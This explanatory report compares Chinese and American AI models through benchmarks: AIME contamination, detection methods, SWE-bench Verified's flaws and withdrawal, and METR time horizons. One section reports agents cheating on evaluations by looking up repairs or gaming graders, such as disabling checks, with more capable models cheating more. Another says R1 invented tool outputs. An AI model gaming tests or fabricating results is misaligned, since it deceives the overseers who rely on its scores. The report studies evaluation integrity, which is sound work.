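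Some of the 2025 questions weren't entirely new either. Balunovic and colleagues found problems similar to eight of the 30 already online, one of them on the question-and-answer site Quora. Most of the eight were easy, and the researchers judged that the overall results were unaffected. Leech points out that such duplicates would make each model's measured fall too small. The measured gap between Chinese and Western models, however, could be too large or too small, depending on which developers had collected those pages.

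Leech says the comparison shows that Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek models generalise less well on this task, but not why. Possible causes include contamination and a change in the mix of topics. He hadn't checked whether the 2025 exam contained more combinatorics (counting problems). Balunovic and colleagues found that nearly all models do worse on combinatorics and geometry than on algebra, so a change in the mix could lower some models' scores more than others'.

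Their own comparison of the two years is a better guide to contamination because it uses human results to adjust for difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 percent better on the 2024 AIME than their 2025 results would predict, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview did about 40 percent better. The discrepancy was much smaller for the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a less prominent contest whose questions probably appear less often in training data. Lemmata's *ai did well on the 2025 aime* (2025), a blog post written after only the first of the two 2025 exams, had concluded that the leading models did about as well in 2025 as in 2024. The two findings can both be right because the post covered only the top models. The adjusted results are good reason to distrust AIME 2024 scores, especially QwQ-Preview's, but not to mark down every Chinese model by a fixed amount.

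### Looking for evidence in the data or the model

A text overlap search, the most direct way to detect contamination, looks for long strings of words or characters that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. Developers use these searches to filter their data, but the searches miss most rewritten questions. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published filters to the semantic duplicates they had found. The best filter removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 11 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1 percent of the MBPP duplicates. A developer's statement that it filtered out test questions is therefore only weak reassurance. Outsiders can't run the search without the training data, so proof of contamination mostly comes from developers who disclose it. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that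 Olmo is unusually contaminated, because that would punish its developers for being open.

Some benchmark authors add a marker, a unique random string of characters, to their files so that developers can filter out any document that contains it. If a model can complete the marker from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on some text that included it. But people who copy the questions to another site often omit the marker, and a developer can delete it, so a model that can't complete it may still have trained on the questions.

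Evaluators can also rewrite the questions and see whether the model does worse, or compare its confidence on the two versions. *LastingBench* (2025) describes one such method, PaCoST, which treats higher confidence on the originals as a sign of contamination. A drop in score could also mean that the rewriting made the questions harder, and a model can be contaminated without showing a drop. Singh (2026) demonstrated the second problem in *LeakScale*, using 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that a model couldn't work out. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, to compare results on the same task with and without exposure. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when the questions were paraphrased, so a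 test using paraphrased questions would have missed nearly all of the contamination. When he changed the structure of the tasks as well, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to mathematics exams, because these tasks couldn't be solved by reasoning.

Evaluators can run likelihood tests for leaked questions on open-weight models because, with the parameters, they can compute the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data than to new text. But easy or conventional text also gets high probabilities, whether or not the model was trained on it.

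*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading methods based on these probabilities. It used 25 models and datasets for which the researchers either knew what had gone into training or relied on the developers' documentation. Only 201 of 335 results, or 60 percent, were correct, counting inconclusive results as failures. One method compares a benchmark's training questions with its test questions, assuming that the model has seen only the training questions. It wrongly indicated that Olmo 2 had trained on two benchmarks, possibly because the two sets differed in style or difficulty. Another method generates its own comparison text and needs far more material than a benchmark provides. The third, CoDeC, checks whether the model becomes more or less confident when shown other examples from the same dataset. In one series of tests, CoDeC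 flagged both the halves of datasets that the model had seen and the halves it had not, so it was right exactly half the time.

An overlapping team got much better results on an easier task. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tested a method that needs only a model's output, not the probabilities. On 11 models with known training data, it gave a seen dataset a higher contamination score than an unseen one about 95 percent of the time. CoDeC did so 96 percent of the time, and two older likelihood tests 59 and 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. CoDeC did poorly in the results above because Zarzecki and colleagues used a harder task, telling apart two halves of the same dataset. Lau and colleagues compared whole collections of text from different sources, and the unseen ones were mostly newer. Checking whether a model has learned a particular exam is closer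 to the harder task.

For Chinese models, nobody outside the company knows whether the model was trained on the test questions, so outsiders can't check how often a detection method is wrong. Zarzecki and colleagues ran two of their methods on small Qwen 3 models and on models from Meta and Google. The methods flagged most of these models on at least some benchmarks, with Google's Gemma 3 the main exception, but the researchers treat this only as a comparison between model families. Lau and colleagues likewise call their tests of closed commercial models mainly exploratory. The AIME is also much too short for these methods. One year's exam has 30 questions, while even the "benchmark-sized" samples used by Zarzecki and colleagues had 2,000 documents.

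Even a reliable detector wouldn't measure how much contamination changed the score. As Singh points out, a model may have seen a question that it could have solved anyway. Even if it can recite an AIME problem word for word, its correct answer may reflect real ability. A government comparing models needs to estimate how they would have scored without exposure, and the practical way to do that is to use questions they can't have seen.

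### Fresh tests, secret tests and the price of secrecy

A new contest provides unseen questions every year at little cost. Balunovic and colleagues test models within hours or days of a contest, before developers can retrain them, and publish the questions, the code and the models' answers. But hard contests are rare and short, so their scores are imprecise. Balunovic and colleagues give R1-0528's 2025 AIME score a margin of plus or minus 5.6 points, but they treat four attempts at each of 30 questions as 120 separate results. Counting only the questions gives a margin of about 11 points. A contest is also fresh only for models that already exist when it takes place. DeepSeek tested V4 Pro on a tournament held before the model's release, so the tournament's date alone doesn't rule out contamination. And a model drilled on AIME-type problems will do well on a new AIME without necessarily being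 as good at other mathematics.

A held-out benchmark can stay useful for longer, include much harder questions, and cover skills that have no contests, such as the software work in CAISI's PortBench. But writing the questions is expensive, and Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions, needed a $500,000 prize fund to attract contributors. The questions also become less secret with use, because testing a closed American model means sending them to its developer's servers. If that developer kept them and trained on them, a later comparison with a self-hosted Chinese model would favour the American one. Evaluators can forbid this by contract, but outsiders can't see whether the company complies.

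Outsiders can't check the results of a secret test. Balunovic and colleagues add that the owners of private benchmarks can give some organisations access and refuse others, and refer to OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath. Secrecy is especially awkward when the model is foreign. If it does well on public tests and badly on a government's secret one, contamination of the public tests would explain the gap, but so would faulty questions, an unsuitable scaffold or a choice of tasks that favours domestic models. Neither the developer nor a third country deciding whether to believe the result can tell which explanation is right.

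A few outside organisations can run tests that use semi-private question sets, such as the ARC puzzles that CAISI used. This makes mistakes more likely to be found, but each organisation is another possible source of a leak. Publishing the questions once they are no longer in use would help more. Anyone could then check an open-weight model's result by rerunning the test on the original parameters, which the developer can't have retrained on questions released later. However, this check might come a year too late to affect the decision that depended on the result.

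## The withdrawal of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair faults in real software. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it became the usual coding score in comparisons of US and Chinese models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, as probably happened with the AIME, and OpenAI had also found that many of the tests rejected correct repairs.

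### Repairing a known fault

Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone had reported a fault in the project, and a programmer had fixed it. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, to check that nothing else broke. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

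The original SWE-bench of 2023 had 2,294 of these problems, many with vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says there were 93 reviewers.

SWE-bench Verified suited comparisons between countries because its tasks resemble what programmers are paid to do, a computer can mark the answers, and anyone can run it on a Chinese or American model without the developer's help. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) notes that people often took the benchmark's rankings as a proxy for general coding ability, though a high score may only show skill at this one format.

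Scores on SWE-bench rose quickly at first. SWE-agent, an early scaffold, solved about 12.5 percent of the original benchmark, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). The best systems passed 50 percent on Verified by late 2024 and 70 percent by late 2025. Chinese models also improved in CAISI's tests, from 25.4 percent for R1, released in January 2025, to 56.2 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. Progress among the best models then slowed, with the top published score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

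### The 138 problems in OpenAI's audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the flaws they reported. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

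In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests require a detail that a correct repair doesn't need. One problem is to make a diagram-drawing tool read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. Its tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One of these came from a code change that fixed three faults, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

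The 138 audited problems are not a random sample. They were chosen because o3 often failed them, and models tend to fail problems with unfair tests, so flawed problems are overrepresented. The 82 flawed problems still make up 16.4 percent of the full 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent. The true share may be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests can be passed, but some may be too lenient.

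### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some original repairs or problem descriptions. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one repair word for word. Gemini reproduced another repair, including the line numbers, from only the problem's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. All three models came from American companies, so the exercise could not show whether Chinese models had seen more or less of the benchmark.

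Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did test a Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the code by changing names, reordering files and rewriting passages without changing what the programs did, and they reworded the problem descriptions. All four models tested did worse on the disguised versions.

| Model | Original (%) | Disguised (%) | Share of score lost |
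|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 25% |

The Gemini model's loss isn't comparable with the others because the team tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. The DeepSeek model lost the least of the four, so the results give no reason to discount Chinese models' scores in particular. The DeepSeek model may have lost less because it searched the disguised code more thoroughly, taking about twice as many steps and reading three and a half times as much text. It might have lost more with a tight token budget.

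To check that the disguise had not made the problems harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 problems newer than GPT-5.4 mini, and the model's score stayed at 17.3 percent. But that is only 19 solved problems, so a loss proportional to the earlier one would have been four or five problems, and chance could have hidden a loss that small.

Leakage may inflate scores most on the hardest problems. When *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the cases it judged contaminated, the scores of the top ten leaderboard entries fell by up to 11.8 percent overall, but by more than 20 percent on problems rated as taking one to four hours.

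OpenAI had some incentive to discredit the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, according to METR (2026). But the audit also counted against OpenAI's own work and models, and OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check.

### A false ceiling on scores

If no model could honestly pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. This ceiling makes strong models look more alike than they are. For example, two models that score 78 and 81 percent would fail 22 and 19 percent of all the problems, but 6.7 and 3.1 percent of the 418 sound ones, so the weaker model would fail more than twice as often on those. The ceiling also makes progress appear to slow as scores approach it, as they did in late 2025.

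A score above the ceiling suggests that the model had information it shouldn't have. The ceiling is only approximate, because a model may happen to choose the function name that the tests expect. Answers to individual problems can also suggest that a model had such information, even when its total score is below the ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, a popular web framework, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django well might have done the same, but that knowledge wouldn't help with unfamiliar code.

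Results on the public leaderboard support the same conclusion. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found that the top ten entries between them solved 449 of the 500 problems. Since only 418 are sound, the ten must have passed at least 31 of the flawed ones (the match with GPT-5.2's total is a coincidence). The paper found no sign that the entries did better on older problems, but this doesn't rule out leakage. The original benchmark came out in 2023, so even its newest problems were old enough to be in the training data of all the leading models.

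### The replacement

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 problems in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS). OpenAI had found some leakage in SWE-bench Pro too, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

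OpenAI retracted the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 percent of the problems were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 problems. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and engineers, with five reviewing each problem, judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). These percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4 percent for Verified, but they leave out any broken problems that the filter missed.

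The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, which is hard to reconcile with 30 percent of the problems being broken. Part of the explanation is that some faults raise scores, because the tests for some problems are so lenient that incomplete repairs pass. The engineers saw this as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 percent. The other faults should make 23 to 25 percent of the problems hard to pass honestly, which would limit an honest score to 75 to 77 percent. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 problems whose tests should have rejected correct work. The reviewers may have been too strict, or the model may have remembered the repairs, guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, or found the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI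 coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Anthropic has kept using these benchmarks but screens them for problems that its models seem to have memorised. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), the company left the flagged problems out of the headline scores for its model Opus 4.7. This removes some of the inflation, but developers' scores are no longer comparable if each developer excludes different problems.

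### Passing without solving the problem

An agent can search files, install software and sometimes use the internet, so it can cheat in ways that a model answering exam questions can't. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025), a post for CAISI, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has built it. The post describes two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test. SWE-bench is vulnerable to this because it uses old software faults, and later versions of each project contain the repairs. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic marking without doing the work, for example by disabling a check.

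CAISI confirmed successful cheating in well under 1 percent of its SWE-bench Verified records, but gives this as a lower bound. On its version of CVE-Bench, the rate was almost 5 percent. In an experiment described in CAISI's full write-up on the NIST site, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated on most of the tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. If this also holds on ordinary benchmarks, cheating will tend to exaggerate the lead of the strongest model, whichever country it comes from.

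An agent gets the same score whether it fixed the fault or copied the fix, so evaluators have to read the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did. People can't read every transcript, so CAISI uses an AI tool to pick out suspicious ones for review. NIST points out that publishing transcripts would let others look for cheating and check that every model had the same conditions. Without published transcripts, a foreign developer can't tell whether its American rival earned its score. Cheating also complicated METR's estimate of how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can work unaided.

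Transcripts show when an agent looks up a repair, but they are less useful for detecting one it remembers, because it may write the correct patch without any sign of recall. OpenAI detected recall in GPT-5.2 because the model's reasoning happened to mention the Django version. A problem can also contain its own answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 review by Aleithan and colleagues, which found that the issue report or its comments gave the solution for about a third of the successful SWE-bench patches examined.

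### Whether a pass means usable work

Passing the tests is a lower standard than the one software projects use to accept changes. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The patches came from five American models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of them had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, without telling the maintainers which were which.

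The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human patches, so METR set 68 percent as a score of 100. A model would score 50 if they accepted 34 percent of its patches. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 points lower than on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches broke other code or failed to fix the fault, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

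The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. In an earlier, smaller study, METR (2025) estimated that patches that passed the tests needed 26 minutes of further work on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole job. It called that estimate very rough.

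METR's review also suggests that correcting the tests would raise scores by less than one would expect from the number of flawed problems OpenAI found. The maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of those problems. If unfair tests were the main cause of failure, the maintainers should have found valid patches for more problems. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because a patch can fail an unfair test and also be bad, and because the maintainers were strict even with human work.

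Test scores can distort comparisons between countries if models differ in how much of their test-passing code would be accepted. METR found that GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models, so models with similar test scores can differ in how much of their work is usable. METR tested no Chinese model, and the gap between passing tests and being accepted could be larger or smaller for V4 Pro or Kimi.

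*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined whether models with higher scores lead to more finished work in real projects. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.0 percent for Fable 5. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, and measured the share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) that entered the project within a week. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 on this share was +1.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). When 1,208 developers switched to newer models in five other upgrades, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

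Hua takes this as evidence that benchmark gains did not carry over to real work, but the measure, like the benchmarks it was meant to check, had little room to improve. The Fable 5 group was already getting 92.7 percent of its pull requests accepted before the model's release. Developers had approved their own work in 95 percent of a sample of 2,019 pull requests, so acceptance mostly shows that they were satisfied with it. A model that wrote better code or needed less correction might not have changed the acceptance rate. Developers who switched models in the upgrades completed 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −4.9 to +10.2 percent, so it doesn't rule out a useful gain.

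The study does make it unlikely that an 11-point lead greatly increases how much everyday work gets accepted. Hua attributes this to developers mostly giving agents tasks that the older model could already do. The finding is useful to a government choosing software for ordinary office work, but less useful to one worried about the hardest tasks a foreign model can do.

### What a government can still infer

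CAISI kept SWE-bench Verified in its 2026 suite, alongside its unpublished coding benchmark PortBench. In May it reported scores of 81 percent for GPT-5.5, 79 for Opus 4.6, 74 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 73 for GPT-5.4 mini. These scores still support the claim that, at a minimum, V4 Pro can write patches that pass the tests for most of the benchmark's faults in well-known Python projects. CAISI, a US agency, measured this without relying on DeepSeek. Some of V4 Pro's score probably reflects familiarity with the code, but V4 Flash kept more than nine-tenths of its score when the code was disguised. It is unknown how many of V4 Pro's patches a maintainer would accept.

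Large differences in scores are also still informative. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 29 points higher than R1, a difference of about 147 problems. Only 82 problems were flawed, so memorized answers to those problems can't explain all of the improvement.

The seven-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro is harder to interpret. It is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it amounts to only 35 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that should have been almost impossible. If GPT-5.5 did the same and V4 Pro didn't, most of the gap would come from leaked knowledge. If V4 Pro benefited more from leaks, the real gap would be wider than seven points. The total scores can't show whether either happened, though results for each problem could help. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any of the top thirty leaderboard entries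 and the entry directly below it.

Scores from different evaluators don't belong in one table. CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and adding a few points wouldn't correct for this because the effect of a set-up depends on the model. Liu and colleagues tested nine scaffolds and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 168 to 317 of the 500 problems, depending on the scaffold, and that the better of two scaffolds for one model could be the worse one for another. CAISI's scores are also sometimes higher. It got 73 percent for GPT-5.4 mini at the highest reasoning setting, while Chen and colleagues got 46.8 percent with default settings and a different scaffold. An official who took V4 Pro's score from CAISI and GPT-5.4 mini's from Chen and colleagues would see a 27-point Chinese lead, although the two models were only one point apart in CAISI's own scores.

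## METR's tests of how long Chinese models can work unaided

METR tries to measure how large a job a model can be expected to finish, which a score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. METR published time horizons for Chinese models four times in 2025. These results are a useful check on scores on exam-style benchmarks because most of METR's tasks are private and take many steps.

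### From human times to a horizon

METR first pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, it counts the task as 60 minutes. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. METR then runs the model six times on each of the same tasks, and a program marks the results. In the original study, METR ran each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

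The next step is to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the time the task takes a person, *t*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent horizon. When a task takes *h*, the right side is zero and the model has an even chance of success. Because the right side uses logarithms of task length, every doubling of length counts as an equal step in difficulty, whether from 5 minutes to 10 or from 5 hours to 10.

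Suppose a model attempts 60 tasks of three lengths, with these results:

| Human time | Tasks solved | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 of 20 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 10 of 20 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 4 of 20 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Making the tasks four times as long divides the odds of success by four, so each doubling halves them, and *b* is ln 2, or 0.69. The 50 percent horizon is one hour and the 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes. The curve also predicts success rates for lengths that the evaluator didn't test, here 33 percent for two-hour tasks and 11 percent for eight-hour ones. Real results don't fit a curve exactly, so METR uses the one that fits them best. It also gives less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones.

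The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a competent person new to the code would need for the task. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. Someone who already knew the code would also often need less time, so METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer.

### The DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi results

METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 13 reports up to May 2026. Ten describe partnerships with American developers. The other three, on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, had no company involvement.

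The earliest report, METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, came out in February 2025. It covers 83 tasks in hacking, AI research, general programming and the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. V3's 50 percent horizon was about 30 minutes, level with the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below the October version and OpenAI's o1.

METR made every task easier than the crime or research project it stands for, so that a model that failed would probably lack the dangerous ability. A low horizon is therefore better evidence that a model can't do something than a low exam score usually is, provided that METR elicited the model's full ability. It is unclear whether METR did so with V3. The model did poorly in a simple scaffold that had worked for most leading models, so METR switched to a more elaborate one called Triframe. At each step, Triframe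 has the model write a plan, propose three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and rate all six. Triframe then runs the highest-rated command. METR spent less time on elicitation for V3 than for other models. It doubted that more time would have changed the result much, but speculated that some basic training for agent work could make V3 significantly better. Since V3 is open-weight, other people could do that training.

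R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released less than a month after V3, had a horizon of 35 minutes. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, from March 2025, places it slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview and roughly level with the leading models of September 2024. In June, METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in what it called a preliminary evaluation. METR's summary in *研究*, the Chinese edition of its research list, puts the mid-2025 DeepSeek models near the leading models of late 2024.

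METR added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to its chart on 19 November 2025, 13 days after the model's release, but did not publish a separate report. According to secondhand accounts, the model's time horizon was 58 minutes at 50 percent success and 15 minutes at 80 percent, about level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Chinese model | 50% horizon | American model or models at a similar level | Gap between releases |
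|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | about 30 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 35 minutes | o1-preview (September 2024) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek's mid-2025 models | not given in METR's summary | leading models of late 2024 | about 6 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 58 minutes (secondhand) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 9 months |

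Chinese models may have fallen further behind American ones during 2025, but most of the evidence for this comes from one model. The measured lag also depends on which American model is used for comparison. METR put open-weight models seven months behind in its R1 report, although o1-preview had come out only four months before R1.

Hosting may have lowered the Chinese models' results. METR can send its private tasks only to hosts that keep no data, so it ran V3 and R1 through third parties. A host can run a model incorrectly in ways that are hard for METR to detect without the developer's help. METR discarded about 3 percent of R1's runs because the host's service was unstable. It also had both models write their commands as plain text. For V3, this was because of the hosting, since DeepSeek hadn't specified how its own version of the model handled tool calls. R1 had no built-in format for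 calling tools at the time. Kimi may have been at a further disadvantage because 13 days left little time to compare hosts or adjust the scaffold. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

### How far exam scores and horizons differ

By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, two tests built from programming-contest problems. But METR's estimate of the length of task each model could finish was only slightly higher for R1, at just over 35 minutes compared with just under 33 for V3. On the example curve, that difference would raise success on a 35-minute task by less than two percentage points. METR called the small gain surprising because o1-preview had improved on GPT-4o by much more. R1 may have been badly suited to METR's agent set-up, but its gain over V3 on SWE-bench Verified was also only 7 points.

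On GPQA, a science benchmark, V3 did about as well as the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its horizon only matched the June version's. METR checked whether leaked questions could explain the GPQA score by testing V3 on paraphrased questions and on 18 unpublished ones. V3 did about as well on the paraphrases and around 10 percent better on the unpublished questions, so METR thought memorisation unlikely. The check is weak, because at a score of 60 percent the standard error on 18 questions is over 11 points, and Singh's experiments showed that contamination can survive paraphrasing. If METR was right, V3 had the scientific knowledge its score suggested but was a weaker agent than the October Sonnet.

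Kimi can be compared with GPT-5, which scored three points higher in CAISI's results on GPQA, the science exam, and had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Comparing odds puts both gaps on one scale. GPT-5's odds of answering a GPQA question correctly were 1.3 times Kimi's. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, as it did in the example and as Kimi's two figures suggest, GPT-5's odds of finishing one of METR's tasks were about 2.4 times Kimi's. On a task of just under an hour, that means about 70 percent success for GPT-5 and 50 percent for Kimi, although an official looking only at GPQA would call the two models nearly equal.

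One reason for the difference is that errors add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 50 steps without an error 61 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it will do so only 8 percent of the time. On an exam that tests single steps, these models would score four percentage points apart. Recovering from errors can matter as much as avoiding them. If the weaker model could notice and repair four out of five of its errors, its effective rate per step would rise to 99 percent, the same as the stronger model's.

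METR's transcripts show that the DeepSeek models were poor at working unaided. V3 sometimes repeated the same failed action a great many times, and it misread its own progress because it couldn't reliably compare two decimal numbers. R1 would invent the output of a tool it hadn't called. It also kept failing to debug its own code, and METR thought it might have done better by starting again. A question with a single answer would rarely expose these failures of planning and persistence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) makes the same contrast for American models, which at the time beat experts on most exam-style problems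 but couldn't carry out substantial projects alone.

### Running a cheap model twice

A Chinese model that fails more often may still be good enough if it is cheap enough for the user to try again. METR found that R1 was 5 to 28 times cheaper, depending on the host, than the older leading models it matched. *louismegatron's shortform*, written by a forum user in spring 2026, argues that Chinese models can match the best Western ones on METR's tasks if they are run twice, and still cost less.

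If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each run, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the curve above, Kimi would solve about 30 percent of tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. Two runs would raise that to 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, which matches GPT-5's single run. On tasks of about five hours, which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solves roughly half the time, Kimi would solve 16 percent. Two runs would raise that to 30 percent, and four would raise it to 51 percent. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, another copy of the post, makes an exception for this pair at the 50 percent point.

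The formula assumes that the runs fail independently, like coin tosses. METR's data on GPT-5 show that they don't. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 solves about a third every time, fails another third every time, and varies only on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on those, one run solves 50 percent of all the tasks and two runs solve 58 percent, whereas the formula predicts 75 percent for two runs. Even a hundred runs would solve only 67 percent, because repetition doesn't help with the tasks it always fails.

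A weaker model might never match its rival, however many runs it gets. For example, a model might always solve 20 percent of the tasks, never solve 60 percent, and solve the other 20 percent half the time. Its success rate would be 30 percent, like Kimi's in the calculation above, but it would solve only 35 percent of the tasks with two runs and never more than 40 percent with any number of runs. METR hasn't published such a breakdown for Kimi, so Kimi's figure for two runs could be anywhere between 30 and 51 percent.

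Someone also has to recognise which run succeeded. METR's scoring program does this in the tests, but a user who picks one of two results at random is no better off than with a single run. Software tests can help the user choose, though METR's review of SWE-bench patches found that maintainers would reject about half of those that passed. An attacker looking for a flaw in a downloaded program has an easier job, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. On a live network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

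METR tested repeated attempts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that give each solution a score. It ran DeepSeek's V3 and R1 for half an hour at a time and used the scores to pick the best result. Each model needed a budget of 16 hours, or 32 runs, to do roughly as well as o1 did with one hour. R1's low price could still make that many runs affordable, but o1 can also be run repeatedly, so a fair comparison would spend the same amount of money on each model.

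### What a horizon leaves out

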